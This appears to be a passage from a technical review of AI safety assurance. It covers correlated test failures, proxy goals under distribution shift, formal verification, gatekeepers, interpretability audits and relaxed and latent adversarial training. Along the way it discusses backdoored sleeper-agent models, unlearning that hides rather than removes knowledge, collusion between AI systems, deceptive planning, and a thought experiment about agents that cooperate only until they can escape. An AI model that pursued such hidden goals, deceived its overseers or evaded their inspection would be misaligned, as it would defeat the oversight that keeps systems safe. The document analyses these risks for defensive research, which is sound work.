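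Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, so chance could not explain it.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching probably doesn't explain them.

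Advocates of N-version programming objected strongly, and Knight and Leveson quote them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who helped invent the method, argued that the experiment measured a casual process and "classroom programmers", and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. In a UCLA study, 82 faults were removed from six teams' programs before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

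Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults doesn't measure how often programs fail together. In their own experiment, many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. The UCLA study had not published failure rates or tested for independence. A later NASA study of 20 programs, which one of the critics had worked on, tested for independence and also rejected it. The reply is convincing on the statistical question, but it leaves open whether a better process would have made joint failures rarer. Knight and Leveson had limited their own conclusion to the task they studied.

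The experiment also showed that redundancy can help. Littlewood and colleagues point out that when the programs voted in groups of three, the average group was about ten times as reliable as the average single program, although some groups did worse than some single programs.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the joint failures came from parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous. Having the programs vote in groups of three still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. A second safeguard is therefore worth having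 even when it is not independent, but multiplying failure rates does not give its value.

Measuring the dependence and correcting for it is practical for student programs that fail hundreds of times in a million runs, but much harder for rare disasters. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish independence at the failure rates that life-critical software requires, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

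### Two safety tests and one shift

The same mathematics applies to safety evidence if each kind of evidence takes the place of a program. Consider an AI system that will fail seriously in use, and call a piece of evidence misleading if it looks clean anyway. Suppose there is a 0.1 probability that the failure will come from a *goal-separating shift*, a change in conditions that makes the intended goal and a proxy goal call for different behaviour. Otherwise, the failure will come from an ordinary fault that was also present before release. The remaining figures are invented too:

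| Source of the failure | Probability | Average-case evidence misleads | Adversarial evidence misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-separating shift | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Ordinary fault | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Overall | | 0.089 | 0.069 | 0.048 |

The overall figures are averages weighted by the probabilities in the second column. For example, the overall figure for average-case evidence is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.089. A developer who knew only the two overall rates and multiplied them would get a joint rate of about 0.006. The true rate is about 0.048, nearly eight times as high. The difference of about 0.042 is Littlewood and Miller's covariance.

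Goal-separating shifts cause only a tenth of the serious failures in this example, but they account for 99.8% of the cases in which both kinds of evidence mislead. Better testing for ordinary faults would therefore barely reduce the joint rate. Even if both methods caught every ordinary fault, the true joint rate would still be 0.048. The product of the overall rates would fall to 0.0048, so the developer would think the risk had dropped by about a fifth when it had hardly changed.

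Something similar can happen when engineers debug redundant programs. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. Knight and Leveson cite an experiment with eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together.

A less likely shift lowers the joint risk but makes multiplication even less accurate. If the probability of a goal-separating shift were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the probability that both kinds of evidence mislead would be about 0.005. Multiplication would give about 0.0003, which is 17 times too low.

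The example also assumes that the two kinds of evidence are independent once we know whether the failure comes from a shift. This may be optimistic, since the same people often choose the test sample and brief the red team. If the average-case tests also missed every shift-related failure that the red team missed, the joint rate would be 0.06.

Suppose the developer can add a third line of evidence and has two options. The first misleads 10% of the time, whether or not there is a shift. The second misleads with probability 0.6 under a goal-separating shift and 0.01 otherwise, or 6.9% of the time overall. The second is more reliable on its own, but adding it reduces the chance that all the evidence misleads only from 0.048 to about 0.029. Adding the first reduces that chance to about 0.005, roughly one-sixth as much, because the first option still usually works in the cases that the other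 two lines miss. This example doesn't show whether a proof over a set of inputs or a finding about a model's internal computation could be such a third line.

A shared cause of failure has a different effect when an argument needs several claims to be true at once. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied a fragment of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) in which seven claims all had to hold. Assuming the claims were independent, they found that 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each claim. If the claims could fail for the same reason, they would tend to fail together, and the chance that all seven hold would be higher than multiplication suggests. When several lines of evidence each support the same claim, a shared cause of failure instead makes the developer overconfident. Barrett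 and colleagues left open how diverse arguments for a single claim would change their result.

### How passing both tests changes the odds

The calculation so far concerns faulty systems in general. A developer also wants to know whether a particular model that has passed its tests has the intended goal. Let *E* be the event that the model passes both the average-case tests and the adversarial search. By Bayes' rule:

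P(intended | *E*) / P(proxy | *E*) = [P(*E* | intended) / P(*E* | proxy)] × [P(intended) / P(proxy)]

The last ratio is the prior odds, which express what the developer expected before testing. The ratio in square brackets is the *likelihood ratio*, which shows how strongly the test results favour one goal over the other. If a model with the proxy goal is as likely to pass both tests as a model with the intended goal, the likelihood ratio is 1, so passing these tests, or any number of the same kind, leaves the odds unchanged.

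Suppose the payment assistant's developers initially thought there was a 60% chance that it had learned to pay what is owed, a 15% chance that it had learned to pay what is approved, and a 25% chance that it had learned some erratic rule that testing would certainly expose. When the assistant passes, they can eliminate the erratic rules, and the first two probabilities rise to 80% and 20%. The developers should now be more confident that the assistant has the intended goal, but also more worried that it has the proxy goal, since testing didn't change the four-to-one odds between them.

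The tests do help if they might include a distinguishing input. In the worked example, a system whose failure depends on a goal-separating shift passes both tests with probability 0.48. If a model with the intended goal always passes, the likelihood ratio is about 2, so passing both tests raises the odds that the model has the intended goal from four to one to about eight to one. That is a small improvement for two tests that each catch 99% of ordinary faults.

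### Whether favourable expectations are enough

If the tests leave the odds unchanged, only the prior odds can separate the two goals. One reply is that the prior odds may strongly favour the intended goal. For example, the assistant might have learned to pay what is owed until next March and then stop. That goal also fits every test result, but nobody worries about it, because nothing in the training would lead a model to learn an arbitrary date. All learning from experience depends on such judgements, since any finite set of observations fits endless rules that give different predictions for the next case. A critic who rejects every expectation that goes beyond the data would also have to distrust bridges and vaccines.

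This objection is right that two goals can fit the data equally well without being equally likely. Some evidence also supports it. In the experiments described earlier, safety training sometimes carried over to quite different tasks, which should make a developer more confident that similar training will produce the intended goal.

But "pay what is approved" is a much more serious rival than the rule about March. An approval is easy to read, appeared with every genuine invoice and predicted the reward perfectly. The CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level under very similar conditions. Developers who expect the model to generalise well therefore need reasons that apply to the particular proxies in its training data, and they may not know what those proxies are. A record of success with other models is weaker evidence if those models had no equally convenient proxy.

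The evidence for expecting a model to behave well after release can also fail for the same reason. Suppose a developer argues that the last five models behaved well after release, so the sixth probably will too. If none of the five ever met a goal-separating shift, their records are as compatible with proxy goals as the test results are. The records are stronger evidence if the models behaved well under changes that would have exposed a proxy. Even then, the sixth model may be more capable or have new tools, in which case predicting its behavior from theirs also means generalizing across a distribution shift.

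How good the odds need to be depends on the stakes. If the developers of the payment assistant had reason to put the odds at 99 to 1 and the chance of a goal-separating shift at 10%, the chance of a failure from this cause would be about one in a thousand. Many companies would accept that risk for an assistant whose mistakes they can reverse, but few people would accept it for a system that could cause a catastrophe. In both cases, the developers' confidence about the system's goal comes from their beliefs about training, so a safety case should state and defend those beliefs instead of presenting the confidence as a result of the two tests.

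### Shared failure modes among alignment techniques

The same problem affects the techniques developers use to make models safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines *defence in depth*, which means using several safeguards so that if one fails, the others still protect. If ten safeguards each have a one in ten chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is one in ten.

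To see which case is closer to reality, Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them, such as sudden jumps in capability, early deception by the model and collusion between AI systems. Training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI system, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model are all inexpensive to use with present models, but they share most of their weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques could fail under the same condition, in which a model generalizes from its alignment training in a dangerous way, for example by behaving well only in situations like those in training. The exception was Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect it to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would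 have strong reasons not to use it.

They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique whose failures are less correlated with those of the other techniques, even if it fails more often. The worked example shows why this can be right when choosing a third line of evidence.

Dung and Mai's comparison is a theoretical analysis, which they describe as highly exploratory. It mostly records whether a condition could defeat a technique, not how likely that is. Two techniques with the same weakness may still fail at different times. The comparison also leaves out safety evaluations, so it does not directly compare average-case testing with red-teaming. As some experimental support for the general concern, they cite a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to misbehave when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Training on human feedback, training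 on examples of good behaviour and adversarial training could all fail to remove the misbehaviour, even in combination.

The most promising pair of techniques in Dung and Mai's comparison, *debate* and *representation engineering*, has nearly opposite weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Debate might expose a deceptive model but is vulnerable to collusion. Collusion doesn't affect representation engineering, but the technique might not work on a model that became deceptive early in training. Dung and Mai think only one of their seven conditions, dangerous generalization from training, would threaten both.

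## Properties proved for every input in a set

Average-case testing and adversarial training both examine inputs one at a time, but a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many at once. A proof might therefore still provide useful evidence when a goal-separating shift makes both kinds of testing misleading.

### Bounding instead of sampling

A *certificate* is a proof that a model's output never enters a forbidden region for any input in a stated set. If *f* is the model, *X* the input set and *B* the forbidden region, the certificate proves that

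*f*(*x*) ∉ *B* for every *x* ∈ *X*

Verification tools usually check whether any input *x* in *X* leads to a forbidden output (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). The property holds exactly when no such input exists. A tool can prove this by calculating a range that must contain every possible output for inputs in *X*, then checking that the range does not overlap *B*, the set of forbidden outputs.

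A one-input network is enough to show the method. The function ReLU(*z*), a common building block of neural networks, equals *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. Let

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1) + 5·ReLU(*x* − 2)

and suppose that outputs above 1 are forbidden and that *X* is the interval from 0 to 2.

The method that requires the least computation, *interval bound propagation*, computes a range for each part separately. On *X*, ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 2, ReLU(*x* − 1) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(*x* − 2) is always 0. The total therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range is correct but does not prove the property, because it includes values above 1.

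The range is too wide because the method ignores that both terms depend on the same *x*. A total of 2 would need *x* = 2 in the first term and *x* ≤ 1 in the second. Splitting *X* at 1 fixes this. Between 0 and 1, *f*(*x*) = *x*. Between 1 and 2, *f*(*x*) = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. The function is linear on each piece, so its maximum on each is at an endpoint of that piece, and *f* is at most 1 on all of *X*.

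A widely used method called CROWN can reach the same result without splitting. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and tracks how those lines depend on the original input. Since ReLU(*x* − 1) is never less than *x* − 1, *f*(*x*) is at most *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. Using 0 as the lower line is also valid but gives only *f*(*x*) ≤ 2, so a refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes to find the tightest bound. If the result is still inconclusive, *branch and bound* splits the problem into smaller cases and calculates new bounds for each.

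At *x* = 3, the network's output is 3 − 2 + 5 = 6. This doesn't contradict the certificate, because 3 is outside *X*. The last term is zero everywhere on *X*, so the proof would be the same if that term's coefficient were 0 or 500 instead of 5. With a coefficient of 0, the network would be safe for every input. The counterpart of Premise 1 for proofs is therefore that two models that behave identically on *X* satisfy the same properties there, however much they differ elsewhere.

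### Proof and the adversary's search

Christiano describes verification as the *dual* of adversarial search. The adversary looks for an input that causes a failure, while verification tries to prove that none exists. The most direct proof would show that each input is safe, but it would be exponentially long. Verification shortens the proof by giving the adversary extra powers. If even this stronger adversary cannot cause a failure, no real input can.

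In the example, interval bounds allow *x* to have one value in the first term and a different value in the second. This permits a value of 2, which no real input produces, so the proof fails even though the network is safe on *X*. CROWN uses the same *x* throughout but allows any value between the two lines for each ReLU. The resulting bounds are tight enough for the proof to succeed.

A proof attempt also fails more safely than a search. An unsafe model looks safe if the adversary is too weak, but a verifier that is too weak produces no certificate. For example, if the factors of RSA-2048 trigger unsafe behavior in a model, an adversary might never find them, but no correct proof could show that the model is safe on an input set that includes them, because it isn't. A proof therefore solves the problem of weak search within *X*, but the choice of *X* remains a problem.

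### Three choices of input set

The most widely studied property is *local robustness*, which requires a classifier to give the same correct answer for every input within a small distance of a known example. Developers have to specify the examples, the distance measure and the maximum distance, but they do not need a general definition of a correct answer, because they use each example's correct answer for all the inputs near it.

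Distribution shift can defeat this kind of claim. Suppose the payment assistant's developers prove that small changes in a scanned invoice never change its decision. An assistant that pays any approved invoice, whether or not the goods arrived, could satisfy this property. An approved invoice for missing goods would lie outside the neighbourhood of every training invoice, since no such invoice appeared in training. Enlarging the neighbourhoods could be harmful. If one included a correctly paid invoice with its delivery record changed to "not delivered", local robustness would require the assistant to pay the changed invoice too.

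The shape of a neighbourhood also affects how informative a bound is. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared two attention heads (components that combine information from different words) in a very small language model. Bounds over a set fitted to actual paraphrases could distinguish the two heads, but bounds over a ball of fixed radius could not.

Researchers can also build an expected shift into the set. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that uses a generative model trained to slant images of handwritten digits. The task is to prove that a classifier reads a digit correctly in every version that the generative model produces within a certain range. The proof covers only this kind of slant, as the generative model learned it.

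Developers can instead describe an operating domain by listing the variables that define a situation and the permitted range of each. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers describing the state of the aircraft, and its properties cover all combinations within given ranges of those numbers, whether or not any flight has produced them.

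For the payment assistant, let *a* be 1 if someone has approved the invoice and 0 otherwise, and let *d* be 1 if the records show a delivery and 0 otherwise. The property is that the assistant never pays when *d* = 0. If *X* contains all four combinations of *a* and *d*, an assistant that pays every approved invoice fails on (*a*, *d*) = (1, 0), and the proof attempt exposes the proxy goal. The developers only need to let approval and delivery vary independently, even if they don't foresee that another AI system will one day approve invoices carelessly.

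But they might describe the domain from their knowledge of the office, where clerks approve exactly the invoices whose goods arrived. *X* would then contain only (1, 1) and (0, 0). The assistant would satisfy the property, but the certificate would not cover the inputs that the tests missed.

**All possible inputs.** If *X* contains every input the model can receive, no shift can produce an input outside it. Developers must then define forbidden behaviour for every input, including ones they have not anticipated. "Never prints a particular word" is easy to define for a language model, but proving it is of little use. A proof that the model never helps with fraud would be useful, but nobody has a formal definition of helping with fraud that works for every possible text.

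Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, prove *global robustness*, a property that doesn't require defining the correct answer. Their version requires any two sufficiently similar inputs to receive the same classification whenever the network is confident about both. The confidence condition is necessary because any network that sorts a continuous range of inputs into classes must change its answer somewhere. Proving the property takes a lot of computation because the verifier has to compare two runs of the network. Earlier methods could handle only about 15 ReLU neurons, and the new one handles up to 500. Global robustness shows only that a network is consistent, so a network that follows a rule such as "pay what is approved" can have the property even if the rule sometimes gives the wrong answer.

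| Input set | Can distribution shift defeat the claim? | What developers must specify | Cost of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neighbourhoods | Yes, whenever an input falls outside them | Examples, distance and limit | Lowest, but still high for large networks |
| Operating domain | Yes, if it omits a variable, value or combination that occurs in use | Variables, ranges and forbidden outputs | Practical for small networks with few inputs |
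| All inputs | Not through the inputs, but the definition of "forbidden" may stop matching real harm | Forbidden behaviour for every input | Usually out of reach except for very small networks or simple properties |

### Frequencies and foresight

A certificate does not depend on how often each input occurs. If it covers *X*, then for any deployment distribution *D*,

P_D(*f*(*x*) ∈ *B*) ≤ P_D(*x* ∉ *X*)

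The chance of a forbidden output is at most the chance that an input falls outside the set. If every deployment input is in *X*, the chance is zero, even if inputs that were extremely rare in testing become common. This is an advantage over an average-case guarantee. The minimax-regret theorem has a similar advantage, since it holds for any distribution over its specified levels. In the toy network, if deployment inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 3, the bound is one third. The actual failure rate is also one third, because every input above 2 gives an output above 1.

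A certificate depends on the developers' foresight, because they have to choose an *X* that covers deployment and a *B* that still describes what is harmful there. For example, they might prove that the assistant never pays unless the records show a delivery. If a supplier then learns to forge those records, the assistant will pay for missing goods without violating the property.

Developers can sometimes reduce the risk of choosing too small an *X* by having the system check each input and stop if it is outside *X*. The toy network would then stop at *x* = 3 instead of giving an answer. Choosing too small an *X* would make the system less useful rather than unsafe, provided that stopping is safe and the system can detect whether an input is in *X*. This works best for an operating domain with clear limits. If *X* consisted of small neighbourhoods, the system would stop on almost every input.

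How much a proof adds therefore depends on whether its input set omits the same conditions as the tests. In the earlier worked example, both kinds of testing misled in 4.8% of serious failures. If the developers left the relevant condition out of *X* in a quarter of those cases, and the proof always succeeded in them, all three lines of evidence would mislead in 1.2% of serious failures. If the same assumption shaped both the tests and *X*, the developers might leave the condition out every time. The figure would then stay at 4.8%, even though the certificate might make everyone more confident.

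Christiano suggested that a trusted but slow model of a human overseer could define forbidden behaviour. Verification would then show that a fast model never does anything the slow one would reject. This could work because the slow model would not need to run after release. But someone would still have to establish that the slow model judges unfamiliar inputs correctly, so the original problem remains for that model.

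### From outputs to effects

So far the forbidden region has contained outputs, such as a payment order. Developers usually care about effects, such as whether the company runs out of money. To prove something about effects, they need a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's actions change its surroundings. If *s* is the current state of the world and *W* is the world model, the next state is

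*s*′ = *W*(*s*, *f*(*s*))

A common method is to find a set of states that the system can never leave once inside. The developers prove that the set contains the starting state and no harmful states, and that whenever *s* is in the set, the next state *W*(*s*, *f*(*s*)) is too. The system then stays safe for any number of steps. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark of this kind, which requires tools to check two conditions across the whole bounded state space of a control task. The tasks have only two to six state variables, and the benchmark's proposers had to build the system's dynamics into the network being verified.

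Suppose the payment assistant never pays out more than the current balance. In the developers' world model, the balance falls only when the assistant makes a payment, so the account never becomes overdrawn. The bank then introduces a monthly fee and charges it just after the assistant has paid out the whole balance, which overdraws the account. The assistant behaved as the developers had proved it would, but their world model was wrong because it didn't include bank fees.

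Developers can allow for fees up to some limit and have the assistant keep a reserve, but this again covers only changes that someone has considered. If they allow for every conceivable change, the property may be impossible for any system to satisfy.

The world model may also be machine-learned. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark for keeping a quadcopter stable, in which a small neural network was trained to approximate the drone's motion. A proof about the controller and this network together applies to a real drone only as far as the approximation is accurate, and evidence of its accuracy comes from sampled flights or simulations. A distribution shift could then be another shared cause of failure, making the world model wrong at the same time as it brings the controller inputs that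 testing missed.

### How far verification scales

Verifying ReLU networks is hard even when *X* and *B* are simple. Each neuron can be on or off, so the 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or more than 10⁹⁰. Good bounds eliminate most of these at once, but local robustness for ReLU networks is NP-complete, and a verifier that always gives a definite answer may need exponential time in the worst case. Bounds that take little compute also become much looser in deeper networks. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval bounds for part of a CROWN calculation, the final bounds moved by about 4 to 6 for one network and by about 750 to 800 for a similar but deeper one.

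The annual VNN-COMP competition tests what current verification tools can do. In 2026, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 tasks (94%) within the time limits, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers wrote it over two months with an AI coding tool, mostly running Claude Opus 4.8, so AI is already reducing the work of writing verification software.

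The success rate reflects the tasks that people chose to submit. The largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, accounted for only 18 tasks, some of which varied just a single pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are harder to verify. The two networks in the vision transformer benchmark had fewer than 80,000 parameters each, and Kaulen and colleagues report that the benchmark's proposers had deliberately cut the number of layers and attention heads for this reason.

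Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. Christiano thought this might make verification feasible if the property is easy to satisfy and the model satisfies it with room to spare. Ladner and colleagues give results for image classifiers trained this way. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images for which the verifier proves that the network correctly classifies the image and every image in the surrounding neighbourhood.

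| Image set | Maximum change to each pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255 | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Many correct classifications have no certificate, even for changes too small for most people to notice. The network trained for the larger changes is also much less accurate on ordinary images. Christiano's hope may still be justified for an easier property, since a network can avoid one catastrophic action without classifying every image correctly.

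The verifier is also software and may contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and another tool did so 955 times, partly because of a late bug in its output. In the long term, the organisers aim to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

Complete verification is still infeasible for language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about 10⁴⁷ different texts of only ten tokens, so verification requires some structure that covers many texts at once. One competition benchmark converts sentences into lists of 30 numbers and defines a box that contains the paraphrases of each sentence. The competing tools then verify a classifier with about 4,000 parameters for every point in that box. The proof does not cover the language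 model that converts the sentences, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model, so they obtain bounds one layer at a time for simplified networks that stand in for parts of models such as GPT-2. They build each layer's input set around internal states produced by sampled paraphrases. The proof covers everything in that set, but they have not proved that every paraphrase produces a state in it. They also found that GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21% of paraphrases that replaced one word with a synonym, so no verifier could certify that the prediction stays the same in those cases.

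"Verification" can also mean proving which version of a model is running. This was a major topic at a May 2026 meeting, described in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), on how outsiders can obtain trustworthy evidence about AI systems without full access to them. It matters for certificates because a proof about one set of weights doesn't apply if the company deploys another. But proving a model's identity doesn't show how the model behaves on new inputs.

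### Compact proofs

Knowing how a network works can reduce the computation needed to prove something about it. Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Running a model on every input would give its exact accuracy, but four numbers between 0 and 63 allow about 17 million inputs, and each additional number multiplies the total by 64. A proof can be shorter if it relies on an account of how the model finds the largest number.

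The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how a model works, and a more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent structure, because a proof must allow for all of them having the same sign. For example, 1,000 errors of 0.01 each could add up to 10, although the total would typically be only about 0.3 if their signs were random.

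They proved a lower bound on average accuracy across all inputs. A proof of 99% accuracy on 17 million equally likely inputs would allow wrong answers on about 170,000 of them, and a distribution shift could make those inputs common. So only a worst-case guarantee holds regardless of how often each input occurs.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out the most ambitious proposal in this area. The proposal combines a world model, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. The AI system could be very capable and poorly understood, because a separate *gatekeeper* would allow only actions that passed the check.

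A gatekeeper can make it unnecessary to verify a large network. For the payment assistant, a few lines of ordinary code could block any payment without a delivery record. Engineers could prove that this code works for every possible output from the assistant, whatever goal it has learned. This is a stronger answer to premise 1 than any test of the assistant, but it works only because delivery records are a simple and fairly reliable sign of what the company owes.

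Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs about the physical world can at best cover rough approximations of it, and that the most serious threats from AI are too complex to model. This objection is strong against a claim such as "this plan will not harm society", because nobody has a world model that could support it. The objection is much weaker against claims about software and computer chips, which engineers design to follow precise rules.

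The largest public programme in this area has moved towards software and chips. ARIA, a British government research agency, started Safeguarded AI in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. In November 2025, ARIA announced that it would stop investing in specialised AI systems designed to use the programme's tools and would expand the tools instead, because general AI models had improved so quickly (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). It redirected £18 million set aside for training models. ARIA expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics (*Safeguarded AI*).

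Under the revised plan, large numbers of AI agents would use ARIA's tools to produce formally verified artifacts, such as programs with proofs attached. A reliable proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so users do not have to trust the agent that wrote the program or know what goal it learned. Distribution shift in the agent's own inputs cannot invalidate a proof once the checker has accepted it. But an agent with the wrong goal could still write a program that meets the specification and does harm the specification does not cover, such as leaking data through the timing of its responses.

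## Properties of a model's internal mechanisms

A proof about a set of inputs is useful only if someone chose the right set. Mechanism-level properties might require less foresight, because researchers can study how a model produces its outputs using inputs they already have. Christiano has argued that a dangerous model's internal computation should reveal the danger even if the model behaves well on all of those inputs.

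### Why a hidden failure should leave traces

A malign failure requires competence, which a network gains only through training. Training adjusts the parts of the network that affect its outputs on training inputs, so a part that does nothing on those inputs, like the toy network's unit that stayed at zero throughout its input set, cannot become competent. If a model could pursue the wrong goal skilfully, the mechanism for doing so must therefore already be active on training inputs, where it happens to produce good behaviour. Researchers could then look for that mechanism on ordinary data, without finding the input that triggers the failure.

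Christiano imagines aliens who simulate human evolution to produce mathematicians. They take some people out of the simulation, set them problems, and over several generations weed out anyone who doesn't cooperate. Judging by behaviour alone, the aliens might conclude that humans faithfully solve any problem they receive. If they could look inside human heads, they might discover that people cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop at the first chance of escape. That expectation influences people's work on every problem, even though nobody has yet had a chance to escape.

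The argument applies much less to benign failures. An untrained part of a network can cause erratic and damaging behaviour when a new input first activates it, and the training data may give no sign of this beforehand.

Rohin Shah, who led the study with the misleading guide, objected that the argument seemed to assume a model would not generalise well beyond its training data. Christiano replied that the model may well act intelligently in new situations. He was claiming only that the parts responsible must have done something during training, because training could not otherwise have made them intelligent. Shah accepted this, but he had also pointed out that nobody can guarantee that tools for inspecting a model will show every possible failure in a form people understand. On this view, the tools make a model safer but don't provide a worst-case guarantee. Christiano's reply doesn't address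 that point.

Some recent evidence fits the argument. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied open models that researchers had fine-tuned to misbehave, some only when a trigger appeared. Fine-tuning reused functions that individual neurons already had, and examining the neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. Shone and Dunlap also tested methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a model can fail questions about a subject while still containing the relevant mechanisms.

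These conditions favoured an audit because Shone and Dunlap could compare each neuron with the same neuron before fine-tuning. A developer looking for a wrong goal that emerged during ordinary training has earlier versions of the model, but does not know whether any of them is free of the goal.

The argument is more convincing about where an inspector should look than about what they would recognise there. The payment assistant uses the same mechanism for every approved invoice, whether the invoice is genuine or the goods are missing, and nothing in that mechanism looks like fraud. At best, an inspector could discover that the decision depends on the approval and not on the delivery record. This would still improve on testing, because a tester has to guess that approvals matter before varying them, whereas an inspector with a list of everything that influences the decision would find approvals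 on it.

A model that plans is harder to inspect. The mechanism it uses to work out how to satisfy people could also work out how to deceive them, and harmless tasks would have exercised it thoroughly. Every capable planner has such a mechanism, so finding it does not distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. If a model would decide to turn against its developers only after thinking for longer than it ever has, inspection cannot find that decision because the model has not made it yet.

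### Describing a situation, or imposing it

Relaxed adversarial training is one way to use knowledge of a model's internals. An adversary proposes a *pseudo-input*, which is a description of a situation, such as "an approved invoice with no delivery on record". An overseer judges from the model's computation how the model would behave in situations that fit the description, and training penalises any bad behaviour the overseer expects.

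Christiano sets two requirements for pseudo-inputs. It must be reasonably easy for a model to behave acceptably on all of them, and if a model would behave unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to find one easily. These requirements conflict if a pseudo-input can be any description. An adversary could choose "an input that makes the assistant want to ruin the company", and even a good model would fail, because the description assumes the failure. Christiano would therefore allow descriptions of what an input contains and exclude descriptions of the bad intention it causes.

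*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* replaces this rule with a penalty equal to the chance that a situation arises in deployment multiplied by the chance that the model behaves unacceptably in that situation. A description that assumes the failure then adds little to a good model's penalty, because the overseer thinks it very unlikely that any real input will match it.

The weighting also reintroduces the developers' assumptions. Suppose the overseer correctly works out that the payment assistant would pay 95% of approved invoices for goods that never arrived. An overseer who expected one such invoice in 1,000 would set a penalty of about 0.001. But everyone in the office believes that clerks never approve such invoices, and an overseer who shared this belief might expect one in ten million. The penalty would then be about one ten-millionth, too small for training to change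 the assistant much. The overseer could understand the model perfectly and still miss the problem for the same reason as the testers. Christiano's unweighted version avoids this, but someone then has to decide which descriptions to allow, much as developers have to choose the input set for a proof.

In addition to well-calibrated estimates of the two chances, the essay requires that when the true risk is above an acceptable limit, the adversary could find a description that would convince the overseer of this. It also requires that training can reach a model the overseer would approve. Whether a convincing description exists depends on how well the tools for inspecting a model work when the model is trying to deceive them. Developers can check those tools directly only in situations they can produce.

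*Latent adversarial training* dispenses with descriptions. The adversary leaves the input as it is and alters the model's *activations*, the numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. If the model has two stages, so that *f*(*x*) = *f*₂(*f*₁(*x*)), the objective is

min_f E_x [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ *r*} *L*(*f*₂(*f*₁(*x*) + δ), *x*) ]

Here δ is the alteration and *r* limits its size. An adversary may be able to impose an internal state even if nobody can construct an input that causes it. For example, if a network computes whether its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, the adversary could change the result to "yes" without factoring the number.

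Christiano, who suggested giving adversaries this kind of control, notes that it has to be limited by the right amount. The adversary should have enough control to reproduce any failure that could arise naturally, but with unlimited control it could make any model fail.

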